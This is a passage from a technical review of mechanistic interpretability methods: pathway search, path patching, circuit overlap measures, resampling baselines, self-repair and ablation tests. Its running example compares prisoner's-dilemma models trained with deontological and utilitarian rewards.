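| a → h → answer | 0.2 × 0.9 | 0.18 |
| a → answer | 0.1 | 0.10 |
| a → m → answer | 0.5 × 0.1 | 0.05 |

A cut-off of 0.2 on the edges deletes the two weakest edges and keeps the first two pathways, which carry 0.54 of the total 0.69. The same cut-off on the pathways would keep only the first. The difference matters more in deep models, where a pathway of five edges of 0.5 each passes the edge cut-off although its product is only 0.03. A report should therefore state whether it applied the cut-off to edges or to pathways.

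A computer can search backwards from the answer and abandon a chain as soon as the product of its edge strengths, in absolute value, falls below the cut-off. This is safe if no edge has an absolute strength above 1, because extending a chain can then never make it stronger. Taking logarithms turns the products into sums, so the strongest pathway becomes the shortest route through a network whose edges have length $-\ln|\text{strength}|$. The search must track signs separately because two negative edges make a positive pathway. For example, a head that suppresses a "defect" head makes cooperation more likely.

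*Revealing Pathway Interactions in Network Computations with Complete Path Contribution* (Liu, Ganguli and colleagues, 2026) presents a search that also works when edges amplify a signal. It first calculates the strongest possible continuation from every unit, then repeatedly extends the partial path that could become the strongest full pathway. In Model 1, the best continuation from $m$ is 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72, so no pathway that starts with $a$ → $m$ can exceed 0.36. The search extends this edge first and confirms the strongest pathway without completing the others.

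On a laptop, the method found the 100,000 strongest of about 10<sup>28</sup> paths through a 12-layer image classifier in 11 minutes. In a smaller network, choosing the strongest neurons one layer at a time was far less efficient because it had to examine about 10,000 times as many paths as requested. Liu and colleagues have not scaled the search to language models, and grouping neurons into heads makes the limits harder to calculate. A pruned graph with one number on each edge needs only the simpler search.

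Listing pathways can also reveal signals that cancel. If the direct edge from $a$ to the answer were −0.59 instead of 0.1, the four pathways would add up to zero. Patching $a$ as a whole would have no effect, so a search for important components would miss it. Liu and colleagues found a neuron like this in a network that reads handwritten digits. It was active on images of a 3 but had almost no net effect on the score for "3", because strong positive and negative paths cancelled. Across that layer, cancellation was about three times as large between paths as between edges. Researchers should therefore rank pathways by absolute strength and sum the positive and negative ones separately.

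### Patching a whole pathway

Multiplying strengths is valid only if every component passes on a fixed fraction of any change, and attention heads and MLP blocks don't. In Model 1, the strength of 0.8 between $m$ and $h$ might have been measured by reducing $m$'s signal from 1 to 0. But a change of 1 in $a$ reduces $m$'s signal only to 0.5. If $h$ responds only when that signal falls below 0.4, the pathway has no effect, despite its calculated strength of 0.36.

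The search therefore produces only candidates, and a researcher has to patch the strongest ones whole. Brunello, Cerutti and colleagues (2025), in *IPE*, do this by passing a change along one chain while every component outside it keeps its original output. For the longest pathway in Model 1, the steps are

$$\Delta_a = a_{\text{new}} - a_{\text{original}}$$
$$\Delta_m = m(x_m + \Delta_a) - m(x_m)$$
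$$\Delta_h = h(x_h + \Delta_m) - h(x_h)$$

where $x_m$ and $x_h$ are the original inputs to $m$ and $h$. Adding $\Delta_h$ to the final residual stream gives the new decision score.

Brunello and colleagues also use this calculation to search for pathways. They start at the answer and extend a chain backwards only while its effect exceeds a threshold. In GPT-2 small, the search found 97.5 per cent of the components in the known name-completion circuit but only 47.6 per cent of its edges. The table compares the search with other methods on the benchmark's distance measure.

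| Method | GPT-2 small, names | Qwen-2.5 0.5B, names | Qwen-2.5 0.5B, multiple choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Averaged gradients | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| Information flow routes | 0.42 | 0.69 | 0.60 |
| Whole-path search | 0.02 | 0.57 | 0.54 |

Whole-path search did very well on GPT-2 and poorly on Qwen. Brunello and colleagues suspect that it found too few edges in Qwen, which is deeper. The search also relies on the assumption that a complete pathway can't have a larger effect than the partial chain it extends. This assumption fails when pathways that share the chain cancel each other out. Gemma2-2b-it has 26 layers and GPT-2 small has 12, so for the prisoner's dilemma models it seems better to rank candidates by gradient scores and then run whole-path patches on the best ones.

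Even an exact patch measures a pathway's effect only in the presence of the others. Liu and colleagues show this with a model that computes $a + b - ab$, which outputs 1 when both inputs are 1. Each input has a direct path and a path through the product. Removing one path at a time gives effects of 1, 1, −1 and −1, with the direct paths first, which add up to 0. Restoring one path at a time to an empty model gives 1, 1, 0 and 0, which add up to 2. Only the averages over all combinations, 1, 1, −½ and −½, add up to the true output. Researchers can't test every combination for a long list of pathways, but they can patch the top few separately and together.

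If the two models have the same embeddings, cross-model patching can trace a pathway only from the first component whose output differs between them. To list complete pathways from the input, the researcher can patch between two prompts within each model and compare the two lists.

A list of pathways may contain several routes to the same answer. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku names the capital of the state containing Dallas. They found a two-step pathway, from Dallas to Texas to Austin, and a shortcut from Dallas to Austin. Replacing the model's internal representation of Texas with that of California changed the answer to Sacramento, which supports the two-step pathway. The researchers traced these pathways in graphs that connect learned features in a simplified copy of the model, and they warn that some multi-step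 effects in the graphs may not exist in the original.

### Where pathways for two ethical frameworks split

Yuan, Zhang and Kasneci (2026), in *Where Paths Split*, looked for pathways specific to moral reasoning. They worked within single models, Llama-2-7B-Chat, Vicuna-7B and Yi-1.5-6B-Chat, and searched for layers where utilitarian and deontological reasoning use the same heads but different MLP neurons. They found these "branch points" without patching:

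1. They trained a linear classifier on each head's output to predict the labels in two parts of the ETHICS benchmark, one deontological and one utilitarian. Heads that predicted both sets of labels well enough counted as shared.
2. They compared each MLP neuron's input weights with the output vectors for the first tokens of "deontology" and "utilitarianism", and assigned the best-aligned neurons to each framework.
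3. They marked a layer as a branch point if it had at least one shared head and the two sets of neurons overlapped by less than a threshold.

To favour one framework, they block the signal from the shared heads to the neurons that belong only to the other framework. If $x$ is the MLP block's input and $s$ is the shared heads' contribution to it, those neurons compute their activations from $x - s$, while the other neurons still use $x$. In effect, this ablates the edges from the shared heads to those neurons but leaves the heads and neurons in place.

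Yuan and colleagues tested the gating on 495 everyday dilemmas from Reddit. The model had to give a verdict and then a reason that began with "From a" and the name of a framework. The table shows what share of the two framework names' combined probability went to "utilitarianism".

| Model | No gating | Deontological branch blocked | Utilitarian branch blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 62% | 84% | 20% |
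| Vicuna | 81% | 61% | 15% |
| Yi | 58% | 89% | 16% |

Five of the six changes go the intended way. In Vicuna, blocking the deontological branch made the model less likely to name utilitarianism.

For finer control, the researchers recorded the residual stream under each kind of gating and extracted a utilitarian direction $u$ and a deontological direction $v$ at each branch point. They then made the smallest change to the stream that satisfies

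$$(v - u) \cdot x' = \ln\frac{\alpha_D}{\alpha_U}$$

where $x'$ is the changed stream and $\alpha_U$ and $\alpha_D$ are the desired weights on the two frameworks. A request for 80 per cent utilitarianism sets the right-hand side to ln(0.2/0.8) = −1.39. The next table gives the average gap, in percentage points, between the requested and measured shares over eleven settings from 0 to 100 per cent.

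| Method | Llama | Vicuna |
|---|---|---|
| Stating the weights in the prompt | 15.1 | 17.4 |
| Steering the most predictive heads | 10.7 | 16.0 |
| Steering the best single layer | 9.7 | 16.3 |
| Steering at the branch points | 2.2 | 4.7 |

Steering at the branch points is clearly the most accurate. When Yuan and colleagues steered Llama at the same layers but took the directions from explicit prompts, the average gap rose to about 39 points, so the activations recorded under gating contain useful information.

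The evidence that pathways split at these layers is much weaker. The overlap threshold was 1, so any layer with a shared head qualified unless its two sets of neurons were identical. In Llama, 25 of the 32 layers contain shared heads. Each framework's set holds about 30 per cent of a layer's neurons, and about 10 per cent of the layer's neurons are in both sets. Two unrelated selections of that size would share about 9 per cent, and the overlap is close to chance in Vicuna and Yi as well. The apparent divergence could therefore come from comparing the neurons with two different words. The reported comparisons also don't include a control that gates the same number of randomly chosen heads and neurons.

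The score has a similar problem, because it measures success by the probabilities of the same tokens used to select the neurons. Gating may change which framework the model names without changing how it reaches its verdict. Human raters judged that the stated reason matched the named framework in 81 per cent of Llama's responses and 85 per cent of Vicuna's, which suggests that gating changes more than the label. In another test, Llama chose between respecting rights and maximising welfare, and its choices followed the requested weights closely. But option A always stood for rights, so a bias towards one letter could have contributed.

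Path patching could test the proposed branches directly. A researcher could take two prompts that differ in a moral fact, such as whether the opponent cooperated, and patch the edges from the shared heads to each framework's neurons, one layer at a time. If the branches are real, patching them should change the cooperate/defect score more than patching the same number of random edges from the same heads.

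## Comparing pathways between models and across scenarios

After listing the pathways for each model and scenario, a researcher measures how much the lists overlap. The measured overlap depends heavily on what the researcher counts and on how much each list would change if someone repeated the search on the same model.

### Components, edges and pathways

The usual measure is the Jaccard index, which divides the number of items that two sets share by the number that appear in at least one of them:

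$$J(A,B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

The overlap score is 1 for identical sets and 0 for sets with nothing in common. A researcher can apply it to components, edges or whole pathways, and the three results can differ widely.

Model 1 is the invented graph with head $a$, MLP block $m$ and later head $h$. Suppose Model 2 differs in only two edges: $m$ → $h$ has a strength of 0.1 instead of 0.8, and $m$ → answer has a strength of 0.8 instead of 0.1. In Model 2, the MLP block affects the answer directly instead of through $h$. The table compares the two graphs after removing edges with a strength below 0.2.

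| Level | Only in Model 1 | In both | Only in Model 2 | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Components | none | a, m, h | none | 3/3 = 1.00 |
| Edges | m → h | a → m, a → h, h → answer | m → answer | 3/5 = 0.60 |
| Pathways | a → m → h → answer | a → h → answer | a → m → answer | 1/3 = 0.33 |

Someone who compared only the components would conclude that the models work in the same way. Pathways are the most sensitive level of comparison, because one changed edge alters every pathway that runs through it. They are also the least stable. If each edge independently has a 90 per cent chance of being found in a repeated search, a pathway of five edges has only a 59 per cent chance.

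These counts treat a pathway that barely passes the cut-off like one that dominates the decision. A weighted version uses the strengths instead:

$$J_w = \frac{\sum_p \min(w_{1p}, w_{2p})}{\sum_p \max(w_{1p}, w_{2p})}$$

Here $w_{1p}$ and $w_{2p}$ are the strengths of pathway $p$ in the two models.

| Pathway | Model 1 | Model 2 | Smaller | Larger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a → m → h → answer | 0.36 | 0.045 | 0.045 | 0.36 |
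| a → h → answer | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| a → answer | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| a → m → answer | 0.05 | 0.40 | 0.05 | 0.40 |
| Total | 0.69 | 0.725 | 0.375 | 1.04 |

The weighted overlap is 0.375 / 1.04 = 0.36. If a pathway favours cooperating in one model and defecting in the other, the smaller value should be set to 0 and the larger one to the sum of the two absolute strengths. Otherwise the formula would treat opposite effects as agreement.

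The weighted overlap also falls if every pathway in one model is weaker. If Model 2 were a copy of Model 1 with all its pathways at half strength, the overlap would be 0.5. Dividing each strength by its model's total before comparing would raise the overlap to 1. Reporting both figures helps distinguish a model that uses the same routes less strongly from one that uses different routes.

### How the cut-off changes the verdict

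The next table repeats the comparison of Models 1 and 2 at three cut-offs, after removing any edge that no longer lies on a complete pathway.

| Cut-off on edges | Components | Edges | Pathways |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.2 | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.33 |
| 0.3 | 0.67 | 0.25 | 0.00 |

The models seem identical at the lowest cut-off and have no pathway in common at the highest.

The same thing happens in real models. In *Rewired or Gated?*, Pandere, Ranka and colleagues (2026) compared three pretrained models with their instruction-tuned versions on prompts containing a false statement, such as "Lionel Messi plays basketball." They ranked the edges that affect whether a model repeats the false answer or gives the one it learned in training. The table shows the Jaccard index between the two versions.

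| Edges compared | Llama 3.2 3B | Qwen2.5 3B | Gemma 3 4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 10 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Top 50 | 0.61 | 0.39 | 0.54 |
| Top 100 | 0.64 | 0.35 | 0.42 |
| Top 1,000 | 0.47 | 0.35 | 0.40 |

The researchers counted a Jaccard index above 0.6 as high overlap and one below 0.3 as low. All three pairs have high overlap on the top 10 edges, but none does on the top 1,000. With short lists, a single edge can decide whether the overlap counts as high. Two lists of $k$ items that share $s$ of them have a Jaccard index of $s/(2k-s)$, so two top-10 lists score 0.67 if they share eight edges and 0.54 if they share seven.

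Pandere and colleagues based their verdict on the top 50 and also published the results for the other cut-offs. Fixing the cut-off in advance prevents a researcher from picking the one with the most convenient result, and publishing the other results shows how much the choice mattered.

### What overlap to expect without a real difference

Some overlap occurs by chance. If we draw two random sets of $k$ components from a model with $N$, they share $k^2/N$ on average. For sets of 20 from the 234 components of Gemma2-2b-it, that is

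$$\frac{20 \times 20}{234} \approx 1.7$$

which corresponds to a Jaccard index of about 0.04. Two random sets would share five or more components only about 2 per cent of the time.

This baseline is too easy to beat. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) compared circuits for six tasks, including addition, Boolean logic and school science questions, in five models. They ranked components by averaged gradients, kept the top 10 per cent for each prompt, and defined a task's circuit as the components kept for at least half of its prompts. Pairs of circuits for different tasks had an average Jaccard index of 0.56.

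Much of this overlap comes from MLP blocks. In the two Gemma 2 models, they made up 93.5 and 98.5 per cent of the circuits. Gemma 2 2B has only 26 MLP blocks, and two random sets of 20 from those 26 would share about 15, a Jaccard index of 0.63. A random baseline should therefore have as many heads and as many MLP blocks as the real lists. Li and Subramani match their random sets in this way when they test the effect of removing a circuit.

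Comparison with even a well-matched random baseline can show only that the two lists are related, which is expected of two models with the same ancestor. It is more useful to test whether the lists differ by more than two lists from the same model would. For each model, the researcher can resample the prompts with replacement, repeat the whole search and compare the new list with the original. Suppose Model 1's lists overlap with each other by 0.55 on average, and Model 2's by 0.60. An overlap of 0.50 between the models would then be weak evidence of a difference, and an overlap of 0.15 would be strong evidence. The comparison between models should also use a different resample for each model, so that it includes the same sampling noise.

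Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, measured this noise in GPT-2 small and in the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.2 1B. They used three simple language tasks, including choosing a verb that agrees with its subject, and resampled each dataset 100 times.

| What changed between searches | Average overlap of edges |
|---|---|
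| Resampling the same prompts | 0.56 |
| Generating new datasets | 0.79 |
| Paraphrasing the prompts | 0.80 |

The average overlap for resampling is inflated by a perfect score of 1.00 for GPT-2 small on verb agreement, where the circuit was a single edge. In the Llama models, the average for each task ranged from 0.33 to 0.69. Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable if its average overlap exceeds 0.8 over at least 100 resamples, which none of the Llama circuits achieved.

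Exact patching would not remove all of this noise, because an edge's exact effect varies from prompt to prompt. In GPT-2 small, the standard deviation of that effect was often about half its mean. With attribution patching, the standard deviation was often larger than the mean.

The search settings also affect the resulting circuit. For the instruction-tuned Llama model on a task about years, two versions of the averaged-gradient method produced circuits of 10 and 28 edges that shared only three edges (Jaccard index 0.086). Similarly, Li and Subramani found that two ranking methods produced circuits for the *same* task with an average overlap of 0.23, less than half the overlap between different tasks under one method.

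A comparison has to run exactly the same search on both models, and even then the errors may differ between them. Most of the error that Zhang and Wang found in gradient estimates comes from later layers, which training may have changed in one model. An unchanged component could then drop off one model's list because its estimate got worse, so borderline cases are worth checking with exact patches.

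For the prisoner's dilemma, the researcher should resample each situation together with all its label and layout variants. Otherwise, the lists will look more stable than they are.

### Different circuits for the same computation

Two lists can differ by more than the baseline and still describe the same computation. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* reports this for a copying task, in which a model sees a sequence such as "A B C D … A B C" and must continue with "D". The researchers kept the task fixed and chose tokens that varied only in how common they were in the training data. They used four frequency bands and a mixed control, and ran ACDC three times per condition in each of five Pythia models, which gave 75 circuits.

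The circuits for rare tokens were larger than those for common tokens and had different edges. But the edges that seemed specific to one frequency band also helped the models copy tokens from the other bands. A core of edges shared by most bands recovered at least 99 per cent of the circuits' performance in every model except the smallest. The researchers call this apparent specialization "phantom specialization". It can occur when a model has several interchangeable routes and small differences in the data determine which one the pruning keeps.

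Their tests could also have missed a real difference, so they trained small transformers to either copy from the prompt or answer from memory, depending on a cue. In the six models where ablation had confirmed that the two behaviors used different components, the same tests found differences in both structure and function. This makes the negative result for the copying task fairly convincing, although it doesn't rule out differences between token positions or between features inside a component.

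To check for phantom differences between two models, a researcher can keep only Model 1's edges in Model 2, using Model 2's own weights, and measure how much of Model 2's decision score remains. If Model 1's edges preserve as much of that score as Model 2's own edges do, the two edge lists probably describe interchangeable routes through similar models.

### Whether fine-tuning changes components or edges

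Early work suggested that fine-tuning changes little inside a model. Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023), in *How Does Fine-Tuning Affect Your Model?*, studied mostly small synthetic tasks and concluded that fine-tuning usually adds a thin "wrapper" to existing capabilities. A few more training steps could revive a capability that the wrapper had hidden. Prakash and colleagues found the same entity-tracking circuit before and after fine-tuning, which is consistent with this conclusion.

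Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding Fine-Tuning Mechanisms of LLMs via Circuit Analysis*, objected that such studies chose tasks the models could already do. They fine-tuned Pythia-1.4B with LoRA on five kinds of arithmetic and mathematics problems where it started out badly. On addition and subtraction with numbers up to 300, for example, its accuracy rose from 18 per cent to about 80. They searched for a circuit at each of a series of checkpoints, kept the top 5 per cent of edges, and calculated a rate of change:

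$$\text{rate of change} = \frac{c_1 + c_2 + \cdots + c_n}{n \times \text{initial size}}$$

The initial size is the number of edges (or components) in the first circuit, and $c_1$ to $c_n$ are the numbers that enter or leave in each of the $n$ intervals between checkpoints. If a circuit starts with 100 edges and 30, 20 and 10 edges enter or leave over three intervals, the rate is 20 per cent.

Edges changed two to three times as fast as components, and they also changed faster in GPT-Neo 2.7B and OPT 6.7B and under full fine-tuning. The changes clustered in the middle layers. They seem to matter in practice, because giving larger adapters to the five layers with the most edge changes raised accuracy on the same addition and subtraction task to 82.7 per cent, compared with 77.5 per cent for five random layers.

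But edges would probably change faster than components even if the changes were random. A component stays in the circuit as long as one of its edges does, so if every component has ten edges, replacing half of the edges at random will usually leave all the components in place. The rate also counts an edge twice if it leaves and returns. To attribute the changes to training, we would need to know how much the circuit changes between two samples of prompts at a single checkpoint. Wang, Hu and colleagues tested how the circuits respond to altered problems, but they didn't subtract that variation from the rate.

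Pandere and colleagues studied a change closer to a moral disposition, in which source a model relies on. The pretrained models followed a false statement in the prompt 65 to 87 per cent of the time, and the instruction-tuned models 22 to 37 per cent. Yet the most important attention heads were mostly the same in both, with overlaps of 0.60 to 0.82. Suppressing the five heads that most favoured the prompt reduced reliance on it by 31 to 83 percentage points before tuning and by 10 to 34 points after. Suppressing random heads from the same layers had almost no effect on average.

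They conclude that instruction tuning "gates" the circuit, meaning that it changes how strongly the same heads act rather than replacing them. The evidence for this is good for heads but much weaker for edges, because they compared the edge overlaps only with random sets. Qwen's overlap of 0.39 is well above chance, but Méloux and colleagues got similar figures when they compared a small Llama model with itself. The models and tasks differ, so this doesn't prove that Qwen's edges stayed the same, but a resampling baseline might have shown whether they did.

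These results suggest that the component lists for the Gemma models trained on the prisoner's dilemma will overlap heavily, whatever effect the rewards had. Any differences are more likely to be in the edges between components and the strengths of the pathways.

### Reuse across tasks

A moral comparison needs several scenarios, so it also matters how much one model's pathways vary between them. In *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023) compared the circuits GPT-2 Medium uses to complete a sentence with the right name and to give the colour of an object from a list. Together the two circuits contained 32 attention heads, and 25 of these (78 per cent) were in both.

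The remaining heads include the "inhibition" heads, which steer later heads away from the wrong name on the naming task. These were also active on the colour task, but their signal was noisy and didn't help. When the researchers made three of them and one other head act as they do on the naming task, accuracy on colours rose from 49.6 to 93.7 per cent. So a pathway missing from one scenario's list may still exist in the model but not be working in that scenario.

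As a control, Merullo and colleagues traced circuits for choosing a later year and for recalling capital cities. Only 17 to 25 per cent of the components in these circuits also belonged to the naming or colour circuits. The overlap between the naming and colour tasks was harder to find in larger models. The two tasks shared five of their ten most important heads in GPT-2 Large and none in GPT-2 XL, although several heads in GPT-2 XL played the same role on both tasks. A comparison of scenarios should therefore record what each component does as well as its layer and number.

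Li and Subramani are more sceptical about what shared components mean. In their study, removing a task's own circuit lowered accuracy on that task by only 0.7 percentage points more than removing another task's circuit. The components that all six tasks shared in Llama 3.2 3B were 14 MLP blocks and three heads, one of which attended mostly to the start of the text. The model seems to need these components for almost any task.

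Removing a task's own circuit of MLP neurons lowered the score by 29 points more than removing another task's circuit, but typically only 4 per cent of the neurons in one prompt's circuit belonged to the circuit for the whole task. Neurons therefore vary too much between prompts to identify what is special about a task, while whole components are too coarse.

*Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) reports average edge overlaps of 0.30 to 0.66 between circuits for variants of the same task. Circuits for two moral scenarios could plausibly differ by as much even if both scenarios posed the same dilemma.

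A simple check is to split one scenario's prompts in half and compare the circuits found on each half. *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), a study of models that rate text, reports that in Gemma 3 12B these split-half circuits overlapped at least as much as circuits for different rating tasks did. The split-half overlap is a rough ceiling on the similarity any two scenarios can show.

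### Models and scenarios in one table

The researcher can put every pathway in one table to separate the effects of training from those of the scenario. In the invented example below, each strength measures how a change in the other player's last move affects the decision score. Each scenario is therefore a pair of prompts, one where the other player cooperated and one where they defected. The flat scenario replaces the game with two flatmates who share the cleaning.

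| Pathway | Deontological model, game | Deontological model, flat | Utilitarian model, game | Utilitarian model, flat | Pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0.40 | 0.38 | 0.41 | 0.36 | Both models, both scenarios |
| Q | 0.30 | 0.02 | 0.28 | 0.03 | Both models, game only |
| R | 0.36 | 0.31 | 0.04 | 0.05 | Deontological model, both scenarios |
| S | 0.25 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.02 | Deontological model, game only |

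Pathway P can't explain why the models choose differently unless another part of the model changes P's effect. P may carry the other player's move, or it may just help produce an answer in the required format. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) raises this problem for two tasks that both end in "yes" or "no", where shared components could be processing either the evidence or the answer. Adding a scenario with a different answer format would help distinguish these two possibilities.

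Pathway Q depends on the game, not the reward. For example, it might process the payoff table. Both models probably inherited it from their common ancestor, although training on the same game could also have produced it in both.

If moral training taught the deontological model a general norm, we would expect a pathway like R. Only the deontological reward depends on the opponent's last move, so a route from that move to the answer should be stronger in the deontological model. If the route also appeared in the flat scenario, a learned preference for "action1" or "action2" would be a less likely explanation.

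Pathway S would suggest something narrower, such as a rule for this particular game. This would fit Tennant and colleagues' observation that training had weaker effects on prompts without payoffs. It is also the pattern that noise produces most easily, because a single unusual cell can create it.

Averaging over scenarios would make S look like a weaker version of R. A difference of differences separates them:

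$$I = (w_{D,\text{game}} - w_{D,\text{flat}}) - (w_{U,\text{game}} - w_{U,\text{flat}})$$

Here $w_D$ and $w_U$ are the strengths in the deontological and utilitarian models. The result is 0.22 for S and 0.06 for R. This measure needs no cut-off, and resampling the situations gives it an error bar.

In *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models*, Owusu, Wiegreffe and Feldman (2026) compared models' pathways for anchoring, the tendency of an irrelevant number to pull an estimate towards it. Their prompts began with a sentence about a slot machine that included a low or high number, followed by a factual question. The score was the logit of the correct answer minus the logit of the answer matching the irrelevant number. They tested base and instruction-tuned versions of Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B on 100 questions.

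Within each model, the circuits for low and high numbers overlapped in their top edges and worked well in place of each other. The important edges were in roughly the same layers in the base and tuned versions, but small circuits from one version worked less reliably in the other. So the edges varied more with training than with the scenario. However, the two scenarios were very similar, and the edges would probably vary more across moral dilemmas with different facts and wording.

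The utilitarian model could be harder to compare because it nearly always cooperates, whatever its opponent did. Changing the opponent's move should barely affect its score, so most of its pathways might be weak or cancel out. That would be a real difference from the deontological model, but the table would not show what makes the utilitarian model cooperate. The researcher has to copy activations between the two models on the same prompt, or ablate the components whose contributions stay constant, to find out.

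## Testing whether a pathway explains the decision

A pathway like R, which runs from the opponent's last move to the answer and is strong only in the deontological model, may explain why that model defects after a defection. The same patching results could also occur if the pathway is only one of several routes, if patching damages the model's processing, or if the pathway carries a signal with no moral content. Each test in the table checks for a different mistake in interpreting the results.

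| Test | Procedure | Mistake it catches |
|---|---|---|
| Sufficiency | Copy only the pathway from the donor into the recipient and see whether the recipient adopts the donor's choice | Crediting a pathway that works only alongside other parts of the donor |
| Necessity | Remove the pathway from the donor and see whether its choice fails | Treating one of several routes as the only one |
| Held-out scenarios | Repeat both tests on scenarios that played no part in the search | Keeping a pathway that looked strong by chance |
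| Random components | Patch equally many random heads and MLP blocks from the same layers | Mistaking the general sensitivity of those layers for a specific effect |
| Unrelated abilities | Compare answers to, say, science questions before and after the patch | Mistaking general damage for a change in moral choice |
| Content swap | Patch in values from a different scenario | Mistaking a constant signal, or mere disruption, for information about the scenario |
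| Competing target | Run the same tests on the matching pathway for a rival moral theory | Naming a pathway after one theory when it serves several |

### Sufficiency and necessity

Suppose the opponent has just defected. The deontological model scores −2.0 and defects, while the utilitarian model scores +3.0 and cooperates. Copying R from the deontological model into the utilitarian one lowers the utilitarian model's score to −0.5, which changes its choice to defection. This closes 3.5 of the 5.0 gap between the models, a transfer fraction of 0.70. Copying R in the other direction raises the deontological model's score to +1.0, a transfer fraction of 0.60, and changes its choice to cooperation.

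R therefore passes both tests. If the first patch had closed only half the gap, the utilitarian model would have scored +0.5 and still cooperated, so a report should state the model's choice as well as the fraction of the gap closed. The two tests can also give different results.

| | Donor's choice fails without the pathway | Donor's choice survives |
|---|---|---|
| **Recipient adopts the donor's choice** | The pathway carries most of the difference | The donor has other routes to the same choice |
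| **Recipient keeps its own choice** | The pathway needs other parts of the donor | The pathway explains little, or other components hide its effect |

Both tests should patch only the pathway's own edges. Most circuit studies keep every connection that leaves a selected component, which includes routes outside the claimed pathway. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, this looser test raised the apparent accuracy of circuits by up to 85 percentage points.

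The middle-layer heads that Sun and colleagues found for writing in capital letters belong in the bottom left of the table, while neurons in later layers passed both tests. The researchers also checked specificity by restoring the top 2,000 early neurons for one instruction and measuring recovery on all six. Recovery was usually strongest on the instruction they had selected the neurons for.

### A group of neurons that passed the usual controls

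A result can be misleading even if it passes checks with random components and held-out prompts. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, gave Qwen3-0.6B ten questions about capital cities, each with two possible answers, and selected the 12 neurons whose removal most reduced the model's preference for the right answer. Setting them to zero reduced that preference by 27 per cent, while zeroing 12 random neurons from the same layers had no effect. On ten new questions, zeroing the selected neurons still reduced the preference by 24 per cent.

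Yavuz then replaced the neurons' values with their values from other capital questions, and almost nothing changed. The neurons had nearly the same values on every question, so they were supplying a steady signal that the model needs and showed no sign of carrying information about Paris or Stockholm.

The same swap would work for R. The researcher runs the deontological model after a defection but gives R the values it has after a cooperative move. If the score stays the same, R doesn't carry information about the opponent's move. A signal that doesn't change with the opponent's move could still explain why two models differ. The utilitarian model's near-constant cooperation may well depend on such a signal, which would favour cooperation whatever the opponent did.

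### Compensation after ablation

Necessity tests have the opposite weakness, because an important pathway can seem dispensable. When researchers remove a component, later ones often partly compensate, an effect known as self-repair. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) found this effect in several models when single attention heads were ablated on ordinary text, but the repair was imperfect and varied from head to head.

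One cause of self-repair is a component that normally counteracts the one removed. *Copy Suppression* (2023) describes a head in GPT-2 small that lowers the logit of a word when earlier components are already predicting it. If a researcher ablates those earlier components, the head stops suppressing the word, which partly offsets the effect of the ablation. This mechanism explained 39 per cent of self-repair in one setting.

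Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that much of what looks like repair is a standing opposition of this kind. They studied how four instruction-tuned models judge factual statements true or false. In each model, one or two neurons carried more than half of the effect on the verdict. The researchers changed those neurons' signal in steps and measured the contribution $E$ of each later neuron or direction:

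$$E(\lambda) = \text{own} + \gamma\lambda$$

Here $\lambda$ is the strength of the signal, which is 1 in a normal run, 0 when the neurons no longer distinguish true from false, and −1 when they have the values they would have for the opposite statement. If $\gamma$ is negative, the later component opposes the signal.

For example, suppose a pathway adds $2.0\lambda$ to the decision score and a later head adds $-0.8\lambda$. In a normal run, where $\lambda = 1$, they contribute 1.2 together. Removing the signal sets $\lambda$ to 0, so the score falls by only 1.2, although the pathway was contributing 2.0. The later head's contribution rises from −0.8 to 0, which looks as if the head is compensating for the loss.

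A genuine backup's contribution would instead stay flat while the signal weakened and rise only once the signal had fallen far enough. Ahmad and colleagues found straight lines in 68 of the 81 directions they tested. Of those 68, 52 opposed the signal and 16 reinforced it. Lines fitted at three signal strengths also predicted the results at two strengths in between, usually to within a tenth of the range. The 52 to 16 split may not be typical, because the researchers had picked directions linked to words for truth and falsity. The lines hold only for signals within their natural range.

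On GPT-2's name-completion task, seven of the ten testable attention heads followed the same law, and all seven opposed the signal. This may explain much of the compensation Wang and colleagues saw when they ablated three heads.

If the rest of the network counteracts R more strongly in the deontological model than in the utilitarian model, ablating R will make it look less important in the deontological model, even if R's own contribution is the same in both. Measuring R's direct effect as well as its total effect would reveal this, as would weakening R in steps instead of removing it all at once.

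Ablation methods also differ in how far they push the signal. If a component has the value $v$, its position on the same scale is

$$\lambda = \frac{2(m - v)}{\Delta}$$

where $m$ is the midpoint between its values on the two prompts and $\Delta$ is the second value minus the first. Suppose a neuron has the value 4 after a cooperative move and 2 after a defection, so $m = 3$ and $\Delta = -2$. Setting it to 2 gives $\lambda = -1$, the ordinary swap. Setting it to 0 gives $\lambda = -3$, far beyond anything either prompt produces. Zero ablation could therefore be a mild change in one model and an extreme one in another, whereas swapping between the two prompts is comparable in both.

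### Activations a model never produces by itself

Even ordinary patching can create unnatural states. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) gives a geometric example. Suppose the values of two neurons always lie within a circle of radius 1. One prompt gives (1, 0) and another gives (0, 1). Copying only the second neuron's value into the first run produces (1, 1), which is outside the circle, 1.41 from its centre. Grant and colleagues also found unnatural states in real networks with three common intervention methods.

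Many of these departures from normal activations are harmless because they don't affect later layers. Others can activate a route that the model never uses on real text, so the patched model may give the expected answer through a process unrelated to how it normally decides.

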